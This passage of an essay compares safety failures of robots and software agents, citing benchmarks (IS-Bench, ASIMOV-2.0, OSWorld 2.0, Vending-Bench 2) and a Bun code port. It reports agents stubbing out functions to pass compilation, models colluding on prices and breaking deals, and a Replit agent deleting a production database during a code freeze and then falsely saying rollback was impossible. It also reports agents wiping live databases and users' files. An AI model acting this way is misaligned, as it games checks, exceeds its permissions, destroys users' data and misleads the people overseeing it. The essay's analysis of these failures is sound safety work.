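Stopping can itself be harmful. If a child comes into the room while a robot is helping an old man out of a chair, the robot must not let go of him, and a robot that halts in a doorway during a fire blocks the way out. Designers also cannot rely on one fixed fallback, since the Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over to reach its minimal risk condition. The safe stopping point depends on what the robot is doing and who is nearby, so the second step of the procedure needs good perception as much as the first.

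### Can current models recognise the danger?

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent takes safety measures at the right point in a household task. Its 161 simulated scenarios contain 388 risks. The scenarios are based on everyday chores from the BEHAVIOR-1K collection, with added hazards such as a bottle of oil on top of the stove. Some hazards appear only when the agent acts, such as a stained plate inside a closed cabinet.

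Many tests check only the final state, so they may miss the mistake if an agent puts an apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards. IS-Bench instead ties each safety condition to a risky step. About a quarter of the conditions must be met before the step, such as cleaning the plate before putting food on it. The rest must be met after the step, such as turning off the stove when the agent has finished using it.

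The researchers gave the models three kinds of safety reminder. In each cell, the first figure is the share of tasks finished and the second is the share finished safely:

| Reminder | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider possible hazards | 81.3% / 33.8% | 78.8% / 42.5% | 76.3% / 38.8% |
| List the hazards, then plan | 53.8% / 33.8% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 56.3% / 33.8% |
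| Meet these specific safety conditions | 76.3% / 67.5% | 66.3% / 58.8% | 83.8% / 66.3% |

When GPT-4o had to list the hazards first, the share of tasks it finished unsafely fell from 47.5% to 20%, but the share it finished safely did not rise. That may be an improvement, although an agent that abandons a task can also create a hazard, for example by leaving the stove on.

All three models did much better when given the specific conditions. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models can usually follow safety conditions but often fail to recognise risks on their own. With only the general reminder, the models met between 17% and 30% of the conditions that had to hold before a risky step, but over 80% of those that applied afterwards. This suggests that a robot could struggle in the toddler case, where it has to act before the accident.

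But IS-Bench does not test that case, because nothing in its kitchens changes unless the agent changes it. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Later scores may not be directly comparable, since *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) left out 11 of the 161 scenarios, mostly because required objects were missing or invisible in its simulator.

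SafeAgentBench tests whether agents refuse dangerous instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that it has 750 simulated household tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and that agents refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. The highest risk rate on hazardous tasks with detailed instructions was 69%. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) reports that a better language model improved planning but made little difference to safety awareness.

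A related benchmark, AGENTSAFE, seems to contradict Lu and colleagues' conclusion that recognition is the main problem. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) summarises its result as many agents perceiving hazards but still failing to plan safely. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. AGENTSAFE's instructions are hazardous, so an agent has to disobey the user to be safe, whereas IS-Bench's are harmless and the agent only has to add a precaution. The toddler case is closer to IS-Bench, since nobody has asked the robot to do anything dangerous.

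More recently, *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents, some controlling simulated robots and others using websites or phones, and found that all of them struggled to finish complex tasks safely.

The ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark comes closest to the toddler's situation. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) bases the benchmark's scenarios on injury reports from American hospitals. ASIMOV-2.0 has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous, and 164 images that test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits.

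GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were less accurate about the effects of an action. The best score was 74% for whether an action would reduce the danger and 66% for how severe the remaining danger would be. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower.

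The models also had to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average. If the robot and the toddler approach each other at half a metre per second each, the gap closes by 75 cm in that time, which is more than the half-metre margin in the barrier function.

In the images, the models chose objects that violated the robot's limits between 39% and 75% of the time. Longer reasoning helped every model, but a robot with a toddler approaching has little time to reason. The small, fast models that could run on the robot itself generally did worse than the large ones.

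In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model that directs robots. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model locates key moments in video with a mean error of 0.96 seconds. The example given is when to stop pouring coffee, so this figure can't be compared with the 0.75 seconds on ASIMOV-2.0. Hansen and Xu also say that the model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume when the area is clear, but they don't report how often it fails to halt the robot. Google DeepMind's earlier page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warned that this kind of stop was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Halting would also leave a bowl of hot soup in the robot's hand, within the toddler's reach.

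The newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing the whole procedure. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that it measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain, but she gives no scores. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, objects that such a test covers only the AI model and does not certify the complete robot or determine what it may do in a particular place, such as a kitchen with a toddler in it.

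## Does working only in software remove the difficulty?

If a family asks a software agent for soup, the agent can only order it from a restaurant's website. It doesn't have to carry a hot bowl past a toddler, but its plan still has preconditions: the restaurant must be open, the soup must be in stock, and the saved address and payment card must be current.

Chen and colleagues, whose October 2026 survey comes from the National University of Singapore, compare agents that use computers with agents that use robots. The survey names five constraints that make an agent's work harder in the physical world, and software eases each of them up to a point:

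| Constraint | In the kitchen | Help from software | Where the help ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial observability | A cereal packet hides the bowl | The agent can read files and records exactly | The fact is in an unopened message or in someone's head |
| Limited simulatability | No simulator predicts exactly how soup will slosh | The agent can try an action on a test copy | The copy lacks the real customers, data and outside services |
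| Irreversibility | Nobody can put spilled soup back | Undo, old versions and backups | Payments, sent emails and deleted backups |
| Real-time coupling | The bowl falls while the robot computes | Most programs wait for the next click | Prices, stock and other users don't wait |
| Unverifiable outcomes | The soup may be frozen in the middle | Automatic tests | A test covers only what someone thought to check |

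### What software makes easier

A restaurant's database can return "tomato soup: 0 left", which is more reliable than a camera's view of a shelf. It can also reject an action whose precondition no longer holds. Suppose the agent reads version 7 of the family's order, and then someone adds bread, creating version 8. If the agent submits a change marked "based on version 7", the database rejects it and the agent has to read the order again. A robot can check that a table is clear before putting down a bowl, but if someone puts shopping there a second later, nothing automatically blocks the robot's action. The version check covers only the order record, however, so it can't catch a nut allergy that the family has discussed only at breakfast.

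Software is also easier to predict. Chen and colleagues describe a web agent that chooses an action by estimating which page each option would lead to and how useful that page would be. The website's rules limit what can happen, although outside services can respond unexpectedly. A programmer can often try the action on a test copy instead of predicting the result, much as Astra could save and restore its practice scenes before the BEHAVIOR tests. The programmer could check the order form on a copy of the restaurant's website, but the cook might still have run out of soup.

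BacktrackAgent, another system in the survey, checks for errors as it works through an app's screens. When it detects one, it uses its records of earlier pages to return to a useful point. A robot that knocks over a bowl has no such record of everything that changed. But Chen and colleagues stress that outside services, permissions and final transactions can make digital actions irreversible too. The soup agent can empty its online basket, but it may be unable to cancel the order once the restaurant has started cooking.

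Most programs wait for the next click, so a model can usually spend several seconds reasoning without causing a problem. Dragging a slider is an exception, because the agent has to watch and adjust during the movement. A system called ShowUI-π does this with flow matching, the method that Physical Intelligence's robots use to produce movements. Software agents can also be imprecise. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of AppAgent, a phone-using system that can identify the right button and still fail because of a small error in its position.

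Automatic checks are probably the greatest advantage of working in software, but they help the agent only if it receives the results. In many benchmarks, a separate program inspects the final state after the agent has stopped. Chen and colleagues count this as a test of the agent's actions, not of its ability to verify them. When the agent orders real soup, it has to judge from the last page it saw whether the order went through.

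### Porting Bun

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and its command-line version gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in managing memory had caused many crashes and leaks. The Rust language catches many such mistakes before a program runs, but Sumner estimated that three engineers would need about a year to translate Bun by hand.

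*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's code into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

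One copy of the model translated each file. Two others received only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and looked for faults. A fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. When they had translated everything, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies worked through these as a task list.

They then used Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they worked for both the old and new versions. Within two days of the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. By 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

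Automatic tests and the ability to undo mistakes make long tasks much more likely to succeed. Suppose a job has fifty steps and each succeeds 80% of the time. Without repairs, the whole job succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If a perfect test checks each step, and the agent can undo a failure and try again without limit, it always finishes, after an average of about 63 attempts at individual steps.

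As with Thea's evaluator, the quality of the test then sets the limit. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the test wrongly passes a share *f* of bad results, the share of accepted steps that are correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 80% of results are correct (*p* = 0.8) and the test wrongly passes 5% of bad ones (*f* = 0.05), 98.8% of accepted steps are correct, so the chance that all fifty are correct is only 54%. If the test wrongly passes 1% of bad results instead, that chance rises to 88%.

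Sumner's agents had trouble even with these advantages. About two minutes into the main run, one copy ran a command that set aside unfinished work in the shared files. Another restored it, and then a further command discarded unsaved changes. The copies were running these commands without checking whose work they affected. Sumner banned such commands and divided the copies among four separate working folders.

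The model also responded to "let's get all the crates to compile" (a crate is a unit of Rust code) by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepts an empty function, but the program no longer does what it should, so Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long excuse.

He later counted 19 faults that the port had introduced, although every test had passed. In one, a line of code checked a condition and also registered a file with Bun's development server. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent leaves them out of the released version. The released version therefore never registered the file, which broke a feature that updates web pages during development for some projects. The fault was easy to miss because the translation looked almost identical to the original.

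Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. He also supervised the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At Anthropic's list prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Even so, the port is strong evidence that agents can finish a very long job when they have an exact example to copy, a record of old versions and good tests, though few jobs come with all three.

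### Work that changes partway through

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 desktop jobs that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and a bank account, and taking an employee's details from an old report. While it works, a new email changes what it has to do. It also has to notice an inconsistency that only the user can explain.

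The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs and earned 54.8% of the available credit. Since a completed job earns full credit, it earned about 43% of the credit on the jobs it didn't complete. GPT-5.5 levelled off at around 13%, though it used less than a fifth as many tokens. On an earlier version of the test, in which a typical task takes a person about two minutes, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%.

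The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* handled individual clicks and pieces of code well. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed instead of asking the user, or skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. They did worst on jobs that depended on hidden information, such as a detail in an old report, and on jobs that changed partway through. They completed almost none of the longest jobs in full, though their partial scores on those jobs stayed high.

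Later scores need careful comparison with these. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), published in August, let its agent type commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard, whereas most of the official systems worked only through the screen. It also used one model, qwen3.7-plus, to do the jobs, play the user and make the judgements that the scoring software leaves to a model. A model may overlook mistakes it tends to make itself, though these judgements make up only about 12% of the total score. Papers may also report different measures, and the same run by Claude Opus 4.8 could be reported as 21% or 55%. Companies have released stronger models since June, so the current best score is probably higher.

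The longer a task takes, the more likely it is that something relevant will change before it is finished. If there is a 2% chance of such a change each minute, a two-minute task has a 96% chance of finishing before any change, but a 96-minute task has only a 14% chance. An agent that reads its instructions and the state of the computer only once, at the start, could therefore do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, even if it is equally good at the individual steps in both.

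In *OSWorld 2.0*, testers introduce changes by adding emails and chat messages during a job. *Gaia2* (2026), from Meta, makes change central to the test, using a simulated world that keeps changing whether or not the agent acts. Agents have to cope with deadlines, misleading events, ambiguous requests and other agents. An agent that thinks longer may make a better decision but miss the deadline, and *Gaia2* reports such trade-offs between reasoning, efficiency and robustness. It also checks each action that changes something, so it can detect that an agent ordered the wrong soup even if the agent later corrected the order.

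In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent buys stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Andon Labs, which created the test, also lets several agents compete. In one run, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under false names.

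The models began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Any rival that kept relying on the agreement would have been acting on a false belief, even though its own accounts were correct. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but a balance doesn't show how well an agent recovered from a broken deal or a late delivery, or whether its prices were fair to customers.

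### Deleted files and databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building a program with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his production database, which held the live data.

Lemkin wrote in posts from 18 July, reproduced by the Indian news site LatestLY, that the agent had told him the database could not be restored because Replit did not support this and all the earlier versions were gone. He then found that the agent was wrong and that the rollback worked. The agent's claim also contradicted a description of Replit's rollback feature, quoted by The Stack, that covers "any database changes".

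Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Either way, the false claim could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. An undo function is useful only if somebody knows it exists and tries it, and the software engineer Jack Vanlightly points out that Lemkin got his data back because he went against the agent's advice.

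Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures limit what the agent can reach, as safety engineers recommend for robots, and don't rely on the agent getting better at following instructions.

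In a similar accident in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software for car rental businesses, and the backups were lost too. The agent, a Claude model used through the programming tool Cursor, had been working in a test copy. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that one command erased both the database and the backups because the hosting company, Railway, kept them on the same storage volume and did not ask for confirmation. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, but this is weak evidence of the cause, since a model's account of its own behaviour may also be a guess.

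The loss was serious but apparently not permanent. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of getting involved. By then the business had been disrupted for a long time, and ChatAI reports that the restoration took 30 hours in all.

In July 2026 several people reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), said that most cases occurred when users had given the agent full access to the computer and turned off the sandbox, a barrier that confines an agent to certain files. The agent tried to change a setting called HOME, which normally contains the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It meant to delete the temporary folder but deleted the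 personal one.

The mistake is like that of a robot that plans to throw away the contents of "the bowl" after somebody has swapped the bowls. Each step looks reasonable if the name refers to what the agent expects. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI said such file deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even without a sandbox.

One of the users, the investor Matt Shumer, said that the agent had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. It used a command that bypassed the Trash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. In another case, the agent ran tests that emptied the tables of a live database. eWeek also notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 had warned that the model could treat actions as allowed unless they were explicitly forbidden. A user would then have to list every forbidden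 action in advance, which is the qualification problem again.

The clearest claim of permanent loss in 2026 comes from *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum. A user reports that on 21 July an agent in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, wiped the main drive of a Windows laptop and caused "irreversible" data loss. The account has no independent confirmation. Permanent loss is also harder to establish with files than with spilled soup, because a forgotten backup or a recovery program may still restore them.

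These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because none of the reports gives the number of jobs agents finished without harm. Agents under test have also acted on real systems outside the test environment.

### Is the body the problem?

Working only in software removes what may be the most common cause of failure in a kitchen where little changes. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, one team's failures came mainly from clumsy picking up and placing, and desktop agents seldom fail in this way.

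People who blame open, shared and changing settings can point to robots that work reliably on a production line and software agents that fail at office work:

| | Fixed, well-defined job | Open or changing job |
|---|---|---|
| With a body | Tablet factory: 99.97% of operations succeeded, according to the robot's maker | Convenience store: four of six robots passed the trial |
| Software only | Bun: the port passed every existing test | *OSWorld 2.0*: the best agent completed 20.6% of the jobs |

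The figures measure different things, so they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the body and how much from the setting. The jobs also differ in length, with people needing about six minutes for a typical BEHAVIOR task and over an hour and a half for a typical job in *OSWorld 2.0*. The table does show that having a body doesn't by itself explain why plans fail, since the factory robots have bodies and the desktop agents don't.

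It seems more accurate to blame the body and the setting for different failures. A body makes individual movements less reliable and mistakes harder to reverse. An open setting makes the plan's assumptions wrong, whether or not the agent has a body. At least four kinds of failure occur in both places:

| Failure | In software | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Stale belief | The agent follows the original expense request after an email has changed it | The robot heads for a clear table that someone has since covered with shopping |
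| Unlisted condition | The backups are on the same volume as the live data | There is a metal spoon in the bowl |
| Side effect | Leaving out a check also leaves out the registration of a file | Lifting the tray moves the bowl |
| Premature claim of success | An empty function compiles, so the agent treats the error as fixed | The robot presses the start button too softly and records the soup as hot |

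Working only in software reduces some of these failures more than others. It helps most with premature claims of success when good tests exist, as they did for Bun. Version numbers can prevent some stale beliefs, but only about facts that a database stores. Test copies expose many side effects, though PocketOS's agent was supposed to be working in one when it deleted live data. Unlisted conditions are the hardest to remove, because a programmer can't write a test for a condition that nobody has thought of.

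Software actions can also have physical results. Suppose the family messages the soup agent about the nut allergy while it is filling in the order form, and the agent doesn't read the message. The order and payment go through, and every automatic check passes. If the agent read the message a minute later, it could still cancel the order, but once the child has eaten the soup, it would be too late to prevent harm.
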